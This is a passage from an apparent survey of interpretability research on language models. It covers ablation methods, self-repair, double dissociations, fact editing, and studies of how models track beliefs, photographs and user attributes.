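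Bair and colleagues found a clear case of this when they looked for the heads behind hazardous knowledge. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone cause harm with biology, chemistry or hacking. In the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, zeroing a single head reduced the score to about the level of guessing. Zeroing that head had the same effect on MMLU, a general knowledge test in the same format, but the models kept their other language abilities. The researchers concluded that the head handles multiple-choice knowledge questions in general. In the 8-billion-parameter model they found no such head, and none of the methods they tried found heads whose removal did much damage to the hazardous knowledge.

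## Testing whether a candidate module is real

Every search method returns a set of units, even when the model contains no module. Ablating those units isn't enough to determine whether they form a module, as the case of the multiple-choice head illustrates. The table lists the main tests from weakest to strongest, with an alternative explanation for a positive result on each.

| Test | Positive result | What else could explain it |
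|---|---|---|
| Replication | New stimuli pick out mostly the same units | The units respond to the task but don't affect the answer |
| Ablation | The model loses the ability | Ablating any units would do as much harm |
| Comparison units | Random and low-activity units do less harm | The units matter for every task |
| Selectivity | Other abilities survive | The target task is easier to disrupt |
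| Double dissociation | Ablating a different set of units does the reverse | The units only pass information to the parts that do the work |
| Sufficiency | The units support the ability with the rest ablated | Another set of units would do just as well |
| Prediction | The claimed function predicts failures on new inputs | A rival account makes the same predictions |

Replication is easy to check because it requires no intervention, but it shows only that the selection is reliable. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' grammar units replicated well, but how well they replicated didn't predict how large an effect ablating them had.

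A fair comparison requires random units that match the candidate units in number, layer and typical size of activation. It also requires more than one random set. If ablating the candidate does more harm than ablating any of 19 random sets, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. Low-activity units, which barely respond to the target stimuli, provide a further check. The theory-of-mind localizer that Jamaa and colleagues tested did no better than these.

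### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

The effect of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over many texts, and resampling ablation uses the unit's activation on a different text, often one drawn at random.

A neuron whose activation is 10 on every input carries no information about the input, and mean ablation leaves it unchanged. Zero ablation removes a constant that the later layers adjusted to during training, so the model may start failing at many tasks, and these failures aren't evidence of what the neuron does.

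Zero can also be a bad replacement value for a neuron that does carry information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false. Mean ablation sets it to 3, which removes the distinction. Resampling sets it to 4 or 2, so on a true statement about half the draws change nothing and the others switch it to its value for "false". Zero ablation pushes it past its value for "false", which gives the wrong signal on a true statement and exaggerates the correct signal on a false one.

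Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three kinds of ablation on one scale:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the replacement value, and m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the true and false versions of a statement. Δ is the neuron's activation on the other version minus its activation on the current one. A dose λ of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its activations on the two versions, and −1 substitutes the activation from the other version. In the example, zero ablation gives a dose of −3 on the true version and 3 on the false one. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for a statement whose two versions produce similar activations, because Δ is then small.

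Ablation also interferes with normalisation. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into a prediction, it divides the stream by a number S that measures the stream's overall size. Removing one component's output usually makes S smaller, which amplifies everything else in the stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the effect for an attention head that feeds only into the final prediction:

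Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δd

S′ is the new divisor, and Δd is the change in the head's own contribution to the logit of the correct token. Suppose this logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. If S/S′ is 1.05, the logit rises by about 0.22, even though the head's contribution to it was positive.

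Rushing and Nanda ablated one head of a small model, Pythia-160M, and measured the divisor on the tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens with resampling, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

Resampling keeps each activation within its normal range, but it can exaggerate how much the model depends on a unit. A result is therefore more convincing if it holds under all three kinds of ablation. Han and colleagues found a separation that did.

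### Single and double dissociations

Suppose that ablating a set of units, A, lowers a model's arithmetic score by 30 points and its grammar score by 4. This looks like a module for arithmetic, but a model without any modules could produce the same result. Imagine that both tasks use the same machinery, and that a grammar question takes one step of processing while a sum takes ten. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the model gets 99 per cent of the grammar questions right and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of the sums. Now let ablating A reduce the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, and let ablating another set, B, reduce it to 97 per cent:

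| | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A ablated | 95% | 60% |
| B ablated | 97% | 74% |

Both ablations harm arithmetic more because a sum has more steps that can go wrong. A single dissociation like this isn't enough to tell whether an ablation removed a module for arithmetic or caused general damage that shows up first on the harder task.

In a double dissociation, each ablation harms a different task. If the intact model scores 90 per cent on both, the results might be:

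| | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A ablated | 88% | 52% |
| B ablated | 55% | 88% |

A difference in difficulty between grammar and arithmetic can't explain this. If both scores depended on how well the same machinery worked, it would have to work better after ablating A than after ablating B to explain the grammar scores, but worse to explain the arithmetic scores.

A double dissociation doesn't prove that the two sets have a sharp boundary. Units could range gradually from those that serve mostly grammar to those that serve mostly arithmetic, and ablating the two ends would give much the same results. Researchers can check for such a gradual range by ablating larger and larger sets and seeing how quickly the separation disappears.

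Dobs and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained some vision networks to recognise faces and others to recognise objects. Each kind did poorly on the other task, so learning one task doesn't provide what the other needs. They then trained networks on both tasks, and these networks developed separate systems for faces and objects even though nothing in the design kept the tasks apart. Ablating the filters that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and ablating those that mattered most for objects did the reverse. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees.

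This case is easy to interpret partly because Dobs and colleagues chose the two tasks and trained the networks on them, so they knew which functions to look for. A language model learns an unknown number of abilities from the same text. Because these abilities all depend on processing language, ablating units for grammar might ruin arithmetic even if the model had a separate arithmetic module.

### Restoring an ability and predicting failures

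A double dissociation shows that a set of units is necessary for one task but not for another. Researchers test sufficiency by ablating everything outside the set. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, and that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

Functional modules are harder to test in this way. An arithmetic module relies on other parts of the network to read the numbers in the question and write the answer, so it will fail if everything else is ablated. A fairer test is to ablate only the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers, as Shilov and colleagues did with their communities.

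Another approach is to damage the input and see whether restoring the original activations in one part of the model recovers the answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) does this with causal tracing. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then copies the original activations of a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run. If the probability rises to 0.5, these layers have restored 0.499/0.922, or about 54 per cent, of what the noise removed. This shows that the activations carry the information, though an earlier part of the model may have produced it.

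Prediction is the hardest test because it requires a definite claim about what the module does. If a set of units handles physical reasoning, ablating it should make the model misjudge whether a pile of plates will fall, but not whether a character feels guilty. Researchers should write down such predictions before running the model, because once they know which tasks it fails, they can nearly always think of a label that covers them.

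### When other components compensate

An ablation may do little harm because other components make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer causes another to increase its effect. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make an important component look unimportant.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads help the model continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Ablating all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

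Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair after removing a single head as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes overcorrected, leaving the model with a better prediction than before.

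This repair can happen without any component detecting the damage. Some of it comes from the smaller divisor in normalisation, which Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, offsets around 30 per cent of a head's contribution on average in many layers. Other repair comes from components that normally counteract the ablated one. For example, if a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their net contribution is 0.3. When the head is ablated, the neuron also stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

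Ahmad and colleagues argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair in general. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied the dose λ applied to these neurons and measured how much each later component contributed to the answer:

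contribution = a + γλ

Here a and γ are constants for each component. A negative γ means the component supports the answer more as the main neurons' signal weakens. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, with a typical error of 9 per cent of a component's range. By contrast, the contribution of a backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then rise. This evidence covers one task with a one-word answer.

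A newer result suggests that released opposition explains only part of self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports 0.97 logits of self-repair after ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL. The heads known to oppose the answer accounted for 0.32 of this, and increased support from the remaining components accounted for 0.51. Some of those components might be opponents that the search missed, but a general rule that repair is only released opposition would need to explain their contribution.

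Self-repair could hide modules, but Rushing and Nanda suggest that partial repair usually won't change which components a researcher identifies as important, because a few matter far more than the rest. It may still affect borderline cases. Ablating thousands of neurons together should also remove many of the backup neurons, provided that the search selected them.

That condition may fail for attribution patching, which scores neurons in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component by any such score. Their remedy is to remove the known parts first and then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining component has grown:

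growth = effect with the known parts removed − effect in the intact model

This score ranks one of the eight backup heads above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. Removing three different heads instead, chosen to do similar damage at similar depth, lowers the 94 per cent figure to 40 per cent, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of damage.

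Self-repair can also make a shared part look specialised. Suppose a set of neurons serves both grammar and arithmetic, but only grammar has a backup. Ablating the set harms arithmetic but not grammar, as if the neurons were an arithmetic module. Repeating the ablation with the backup removed would reveal the mistake.

### Several explanations for the same behaviour

More than one part of a network may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and these had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a series of logic gates. They also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for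 places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched, in a total of 159 ways.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of interpreted circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several functions reduced the number of explanations, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions. Language models learn many tasks, which may likewise reduce the number of explanations, but the networks tested were far too small to show how strong the effect would be.

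Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but say that anyone who believes the problem disappears with scale should explain why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They also suggest that researchers who only want to predict or control what a model does may not need a unique explanation.

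A claim about a module is less exposed to this problem than a full explanation, because it only has to identify which part of the network does the computation, not the algorithm used. The 85 circuits therefore still matter, even though the 536 interpretations of each one don't. The circuits were tested only on whether each could compute XOR alone, which is a test of sufficiency. If two circuits with no neurons in common both pass, neither is necessary, because the network could use the other. Requiring necessity as well would rule out many of the candidates, though self-repair makes necessity harder to establish.

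### Locating a fact and editing it

People often want to locate an ability so they can change it, and they treat a successful change as evidence that they found the right place. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts learned by GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much information each layer carried. They then used a method called ROME to edit the weights of one layer at a time to make the model's output false.

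The edited layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At the layer that ROME normally edits, facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to change.

Part of the reason is that ROME achieved, on average, more than 96 per cent of the largest possible change in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for methods whose results varied more. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

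Hase and colleagues argue that finding where a model carries a fact and finding the best place to change it are different problems, so they don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Information builds up across layers, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. They studied short factual prompts in two fairly old models, and broader abilities might behave differently.

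This matters for anyone hoping to remove a dangerous ability by editing its module, because the module might not be the best place to intervene. It also weakens editing as a test, because an edit to a candidate module that changes a behaviour is evidence for the module only if similar edits elsewhere are less effective.

### Five dimensions for judging a claim

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers judge any claim about a model's internals on five dimensions and report all of them, including the unfavourable ones. Applied to a supposed arithmetic module, they would mean the following:

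| Dimension | Evidence for an arithmetic module |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Neurons with higher importance scores do more damage when ablated |
| Completeness | The neurons matter for most kinds of arithmetic, not just two-digit addition |
| Stability | Other random seeds, settings and wordings give mostly the same neurons |
| Causal validity | The neurons are necessary, sufficient and specific to arithmetic |
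| Human interpretability | Knowing about the module helps people predict or correct the model's mistakes |

For causal validity, they suggest three scores. M is the model's performance on the target task:

necessity = 1 − M(module ablated) / M(intact)

sufficiency = M(everything else ablated) / M(intact)

specificity = |effect on the target task| / sum of |effects| on all tasks tested

These scores can be misleading when a model can get answers right by guessing. On a test with two answer options, a model that falls from 90 per cent to 50 per cent has lost the whole ability, but its necessity score is only 0.44. Guessing alone would get 50 per cent, and subtracting that from both accuracies before calculating the score gives 1.

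A more serious weakness is that specificity can be high merely because the target task is harder, so it can't replace a double dissociation. In the model with no modules, ablating A lowered arithmetic by 30 points and grammar by 4, so specificity was 30/34, or 0.88. Specificity also depends on how many other tasks the researcher includes. If an ablation lowers the target task by 20 points and each of 45 other tasks by 2, specificity is 20/110, or 0.18, although the target fell ten times as much as any other task.

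Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas may suit particular cases better, that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, and that measuring all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies, especially human interpretability, which requires experiments with people. They propose measuring how much more accurately people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it. For a map of modules, participants could predict which new tasks an ablation will harm. The comparison group should see the same task descriptions without the map, because people can guess from the descriptions alone that two kinds of arithmetic problem will fail together.

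## Parts that reason about other minds

Psychologists usually use a false-belief task to test whether someone can reason about beliefs. In one example, Tom drops his keys in a bowl and goes for a run, and while he is out Mia moves them to a desk drawer. Where will Tom look first when he comes back? The right answer is the bowl, because Tom still believes the keys are there. Someone who tracks only where the keys are will say the drawer.

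A correct answer also takes abilities that have nothing to do with minds, such as remembering the story and noticing that information is out of date. The false-photograph task controls for these. One version uses a timetable instead of a photograph. A transit agency prints a bus schedule, then changes one route to leave an hour later, and the question is whether the printed schedule gives an earlier or a later time. Both tasks involve an outdated record of the world, but the record is somebody's belief only in Tom's case. In people, an area where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. This is one of the main reasons to think humans have separate machinery for theory of mind.

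Language models have been passing false-belief tasks for several years. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, but that GPT-3.5 often failed after small changes to the story. For example, someone who reads "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn should expect chocolate, but if the bag is transparent, they should expect popcorn. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026), by Sahin, Webb and Frankland, reports that GPT-4o scored 9 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0 on stories generated to be difficult. Newer models do better, but no score can show whether a model reasons about minds, remembers similar stories or only tracks objects.

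Early work on the models' internals used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from the activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which probes on the attention heads of two 7-billion-parameter models could separately predict a character's belief and the true state of the world, so the models distinguish the two. This isn't evidence of a module for beliefs, just as predicting an object's colour from the activations wouldn't be evidence of a module for colour.

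### Ablating units chosen with belief stories

Jamaa and colleagues looked for a module by contrasting false-belief stories with false-photograph stories. When they ablated 1 per cent of units in 11 language models, the units they had selected mattered no more than random units or the lowest-ranked ones. This held for all three of their sets of false-belief questions. ToMi supplied 231 questions about short, formulaic stories, OpenToM 686 about longer stories whose characters have personalities and intentions, and FanToM 642 about conversations that people join and leave.

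The bottom units are a poor control. Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by signed t, so the bottom ones have the most negative values and respond more to photograph stories than to belief stories, rather than responding to neither. The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem, and it gave the same result.

Units chosen with arithmetic problems did more damage on all three sets than units chosen with belief stories, which is harder to explain. The arithmetic localizer used 100 problems per condition, so its ranking was probably less noisy, but that alone wouldn't make arithmetic units important for reasoning about beliefs. Perhaps both selections contained units necessary for many tasks, and the arithmetic selection contained more.

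Tsvilodub and colleagues made a more thorough attempt, with 1,400 new stimuli in four suites and 20 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Of the two suites mentioned earlier, one covers beliefs and desires and the other covers economic games, such as the one in which Ben rejects an offer of money. A third contrasts lies and irony with literal or meaningless remarks, and the fourth contrasts knowingly harming someone with accidentally harming oneself. The researchers also asked whether the same units support pragmatic language, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with sarcasm or hints.

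Averaged over all models and localizers, ablating the selected units lowered scores by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatic language. These are regression coefficients. If they are on the log-odds scale, as is normal for such regressions, a loss of 0.25 would lower a model's accuracy from 70 per cent to about 64.5 per cent. Ablating control units, whose t values were close to zero, did nearly as much harm. Ablating the selected units lowered scores by only 0.06 more on theory of mind and 0.07 more on pragmatic language. The 95 per cent intervals for both differences exclude zero, but at 70 per cent accuracy the differences would amount to little more than one percentage point.

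The advantage over the controls also came from only some of the localizers:

| Localizer | Loss on theory of mind | Loss beyond controls | Loss on pragmatic language | Loss beyond controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Beliefs and desires, simple | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Beliefs and desires, conjunctive | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| All four suites, simple | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
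| Moral intent | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Lies and irony, simple | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| Beliefs, desires, lies and irony, conjunctive | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.21 | −0.10 |
| Lies and irony, conjunctive | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.16 | −0.13 |

For the other five localizers, ablating the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores no more than the control ablations did, within the margin of error. The economic games localizer gave by far the strongest result, but ablating the units it selected also credibly lowered scores on two general language tests, by 0.36, so those units aren't specific to social reasoning. Averaged over all localizers, the loss on the language tests was 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35. Tsvilodub and colleagues correctly count this as no credible decrease, but the interval includes a loss as large as the one on theory of mind.

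They also gave 13 of the models an entity-tracking test, in which the prompt lists what several boxes contain and the model completes a statement about one of them. Ablating the units chosen with the belief stories or the games harmed entity tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind. It harmed performance on analogies less consistently. To know where Tom thinks his keys are, a model has to remember which object goes with which place, so some of these "theory-of-mind" units may just be keeping track of those pairings.

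### Why the two studies differ

The two studies used the same basic method but made different choices at almost every step:

| | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli per condition | 10 | 100 |
| Activations | Averaged over all tokens | At the last token before the answer |
| Control units | Random, or most negative t | t closest to zero |
| Model's answer | The letter it writes | The option it finds most probable |
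| Tests | False-belief questions only | Many social abilities, if the intact model beat chance |
| Analysis | One benchmark at a time | All models and localizers pooled |

The larger stimulus sets should help, and so should recording at the last token, where the model combines the information it uses to answer. An average over the whole story mostly reflects words unrelated to anyone's beliefs.

Scoring matters because a model that answers multiple-choice questions by writing a letter must also match its answer to the right letter. Any ablation may disrupt that step, and if ablating selected units and ablating random units disrupt it equally, the extra errors can hide a difference between the two. Leaving out tests on which the intact model only guesses makes an effect easier to see, because ablation can't make guessing much worse.

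I would put the most weight on pooling, though neither study varied these choices one at a time.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found an average difference of roughly one point. With 11 models whose losses vary by several points, a separate test for each benchmark could easily miss a difference that small. Both results are therefore compatible with a small average effect, and neither gives much support to a distinct module.

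### Looking up a belief, step by step

Another approach is to start from one narrow ability and trace how the model performs it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) does this mainly in the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story given to the model, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character has no way of knowing.

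The mechanism they found is called a lookback. The model puts two copies of the same label in different places. One copy, the address, sits next to a piece of information that may be needed later. The other, the pointer, ends up where the model needs that information. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and fetches whatever is stored there. In terms of the head's arithmetic, the weight that token t gives to an earlier token s is proportional to

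exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d), with qₜ = W_Q rₜ and kₛ = W_K rₛ

where r is the residual stream at each token, W_Q and W_K are tables of weights, and d is the length of the vectors q and k. The pointer shapes q and the address shapes k. If the exponent is 6 for "beer" and 1 for "coffee", "beer" gets more than 99 per cent of the weight that the two share.

When Llama answers what Bob believes the bottle contains, it goes through these steps:

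1. It labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. The labels for characters and objects are present at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34.
2. It copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", next to the label "first drink". This binds the three together, in layers 33 to 38.
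3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, their labels also reach the last token of the prompt, by layer 34. There they act as a pointer to "beer", and an attention head fetches the label "first drink", but not yet the word.
4. The last token holds this label until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56 the label acts as a second pointer, and the model fetches the word "beer" itself.

The model processes the story before it receives the question, so it makes sense to store labelled information and look it up later.

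The best evidence for the last two steps comes from an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. In the original story, beer is the first drink and coffee is the second, and the right answer is "coffee". A second story has different drinks, and the right answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the run with tea into the run with coffee. If those activations contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If they contained only the label "first drink", it should answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Copying any layer from 34 to 52 gave "beer", and copying layers after 56 gave "tea". The researchers ran 80 such cases and saw the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

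Another lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The model creates a label for this relation and uses it at the question's tokens to fetch information about Carla. Replacing the activations of the visibility sentence changes the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those of the question changes it only after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changes only when both are replaced, as expected if a pointer and an address have to match. The fetched information seems to be Carla's label, but this can't be confirmed using stories with only two characters.

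This is a far more complete account than any ablation study offers, but much of it isn't specific to beliefs. Bob and Carla handle different containers and nobody changes the contents afterwards, so a character may not know what a container holds but never has a false belief about it. Without the visibility sentence, the model mainly has to track who put what in which container. Prakash and colleagues connect the mechanism to earlier work on entity tracking and expect it to play a role in many kinds of reasoning. Only the visibility lookback deals with what one character can know about another's actions.

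They also tested BigToM, a set of more natural stories that includes false beliefs, and found preliminary evidence of the same steps in similar layers. But the directions that held the labels were significantly different from those in the simpler stories. A model may therefore use different parts to carry out the same procedure, which would make it hard to isolate theory of mind as a single module.

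The mechanism also has limits. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72 per cent of questions correctly when the characters couldn't see each other's actions, but only 31 per cent when the story specified who could see whom. With three characters, none of the three main models reliably solved the problems that involved visibility.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied false beliefs. Their models, which have about 7 billion parameters, read that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. They searched for a small set of directions that controls which colour the model attributes to Anna. Copying the activations along these directions from another prompt changed Anna's colour as intended, but also changed the answer about the real cup, with 89 to 95 per cent of the effect. So the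 models seem to store believed and real colours in the same way.

Another set of directions, at the end of the question, separates belief from reality. Copying activations along these directions from another prompt switches the answer between what Anna believes and what is true, without bringing in that prompt's colour. The directions for belief are nearly perpendicular to those for reality. This is evidence of something specific to belief, but a handful of directions at one token is very different from a module of thousands of units. The method also trains the directions to have the desired effect, so it could find some that the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues guarded against this with several checks, including removing the directions during ordinary runs, but all their prompts come from three templates.

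Sahin and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether the machinery is specific to minds. They compared three tasks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- In the belief stories, someone either sees an object move or looks away and misses it.
- In the photograph stories, a photograph either still matches the scene or has gone out of date.
- In the Python code, "b = a.copy()" makes a copy of a list that stays the same when the original changes, while "b = a" gives the same list a second name, so b changes too.

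In each task, the model has to work out whether a record is out of date. Sahin and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 1,920 attention heads at the last token with its output on a matched prompt, and measured how much this changed the answer. Heads in layers 29 to 35 had the largest effect when the two prompts differed in whether the record was out of date. A largely different group, in layers 36 to 46, had the largest effect when only the correct answer differed.

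The heads that detect outdated records were much the same in all three tasks. Heads' effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.87 between beliefs and code, and 0.85 between photographs and code. These correlations aren't just due to a few heads being important for everything, because within the belief task the effects of changing the record and of changing the answer correlated at only 0.21.

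They then took the average difference in activation between outdated and current records in one task and added it to 22 of these heads in another. On belief prompts, the difference taken from photographs moved the answer by 23.2 logits, the one from beliefs by 20.9, and the one from code by 15.6. Transfer to the other two tasks was weaker. The difference from beliefs had 68 per cent of the effect of the photograph difference on photograph prompts, and 36 per cent of the effect of the code difference on code prompts. The heads evidently carry a signal common to the three tasks, along with some information that depends on the task.

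This result suggests another reason why the localizer of Jamaa and colleagues, which contrasts false beliefs with false photographs, may have failed. If a model uses the same heads to detect outdated beliefs and outdated photographs, the contrast cancels out their signal and leaves mostly differences in subject matter, such as people versus cameras. Tsvilodub and colleagues included many control stories without outdated information, so their pooled contrast could still pick up some of these shared heads, which would fit the damage to entity tracking.

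Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs. It very likely needs some, since working out that Alice missed a move because she looked away is a different inference from knowing what Python's copy function does, even if both results end up in the same heads. These earlier steps take place at other tokens, but the experiment replaced activations only at the last token. It also didn't examine individual feed-forward neurons.

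### Weights that disrupt theory of mind

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, searched for individual weights instead of units or heads. They estimated the importance of weight θᵢ from its squared gradients over n theory-of-mind examples:

Fᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ)²

where ℓⱼ is the model's error on example j. They took the highest-scoring weights, removed those that also scored highly on ordinary web text, and set the rest to the average value of the other weights in the same matrix. For Llama-3-8B this affected at most 0.003 per cent of the weights, and changing equally many random weights had virtually no effect.

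The test included two kinds of false-belief story, one about a container with misleading contents and one about an object that someone has moved. For each kind there were three variants in which the character isn't mistaken. Scores are percentages before and after the change:

| Model | False belief, contents | False belief, moved object | Average of all eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 → 32.0 | 48.0 → 20.0 | 61.7 → 49.0 |
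| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.5 → 96.0 | 68.0 → 64.0 | 60.8 → 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 → 67.0 | 46.0 → 39.0 | 60.6 → 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 → 25.0 | 42.5 → 12.5 | 66.9 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.5 → 54.5 | 10.5 → 13.0 | 38.3 → 38.1 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 74.0 → 73.0 | 60.5 → 62.5 | 61.8 → 63.4 |

The averages usually fell, but false-belief scores sometimes rose. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better on false beliefs about contents but dropped from 41 to 17 per cent when the character could look inside the container. It seems to have treated characters as mistaken more often, whether or not they were. The averages also overstate the damage somewhat, because Wu and colleagues tried many numbers of weights and reported the result for the number that lowered theory-of-mind scores most.

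The same weights matter for tasks with no social content. After the change, most models were worse at repeating a text word for word and at MMLU, the general knowledge test. Wu and colleagues traced the cause to rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors q and k by an angle that depends on a token's position, so that attention can depend on the distance between tokens. Changing the weights disturbs the parts of these vectors that are normally most active. It also reduces attention to the first token, which usually receives the attention that heads don't use elsewhere, so some of that attention goes to the wrong words. Jamba doesn't use rotary encoding, and the researchers found no set of its weights that harmed its theory of mind when changed.

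Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, told Stevens Institute of Technology that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". A model that loses track of positions might well struggle to recall who put what where. But the weights are better described as part of the model's general attention mechanism, which theory of mind and many other abilities depend on.

### A module, shared machinery or several mechanisms

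The evidence suggests that models reason about other minds using several small mechanisms, most of which also serve other tasks. Models bind people to objects and places, look up who could see what, detect that a record is out of date and then retrieve the answer. Only the lookup of who could see what is obviously connected to minds, and nobody has shown that it is used only for reasoning about them. In the localizer studies, the selected units had at most a slight advantage over controls. Han and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the answer, and social reasoning was still the domain that separated least clearly from the others.

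Most of these experiments concern beliefs about where things are or what they look like. Models may handle emotions, intentions and social norms differently, and a module for one of those could exist without showing up in a false-belief task. For beliefs, no one has yet found a double dissociation between false-belief and false-photograph questions. Until someone does, a map of a language model should list these mechanisms separately instead of marking a single region "theory of mind".

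## Internal models of the user and of human emotion

Language models make inferences about the person typing, as well as about characters in stories. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, the model will probably give the rate for the euro. A user model is the sum of such inferences. Researchers have mostly studied user models and emotions as directions in activation space, not as sets of neurons. They can read and change a direction even if no separable part of the network computes it, so finding a direction doesn't show that there is a module.

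### Reading a direction and steering with it

A typical probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the residual stream at one token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of w to h while the model runs. Suppose h is (−1, −0.5), w is (0.6, 0.8) and b is 0. Then w · h is −1, and the probe gives the attribute a probability of 27 per cent. Adding 3w to h raises w · h to 2 and the probability to 88 per cent. This increase would happen even if the model didn't use the direction, so only a change in the model's answers is evidence that it does.

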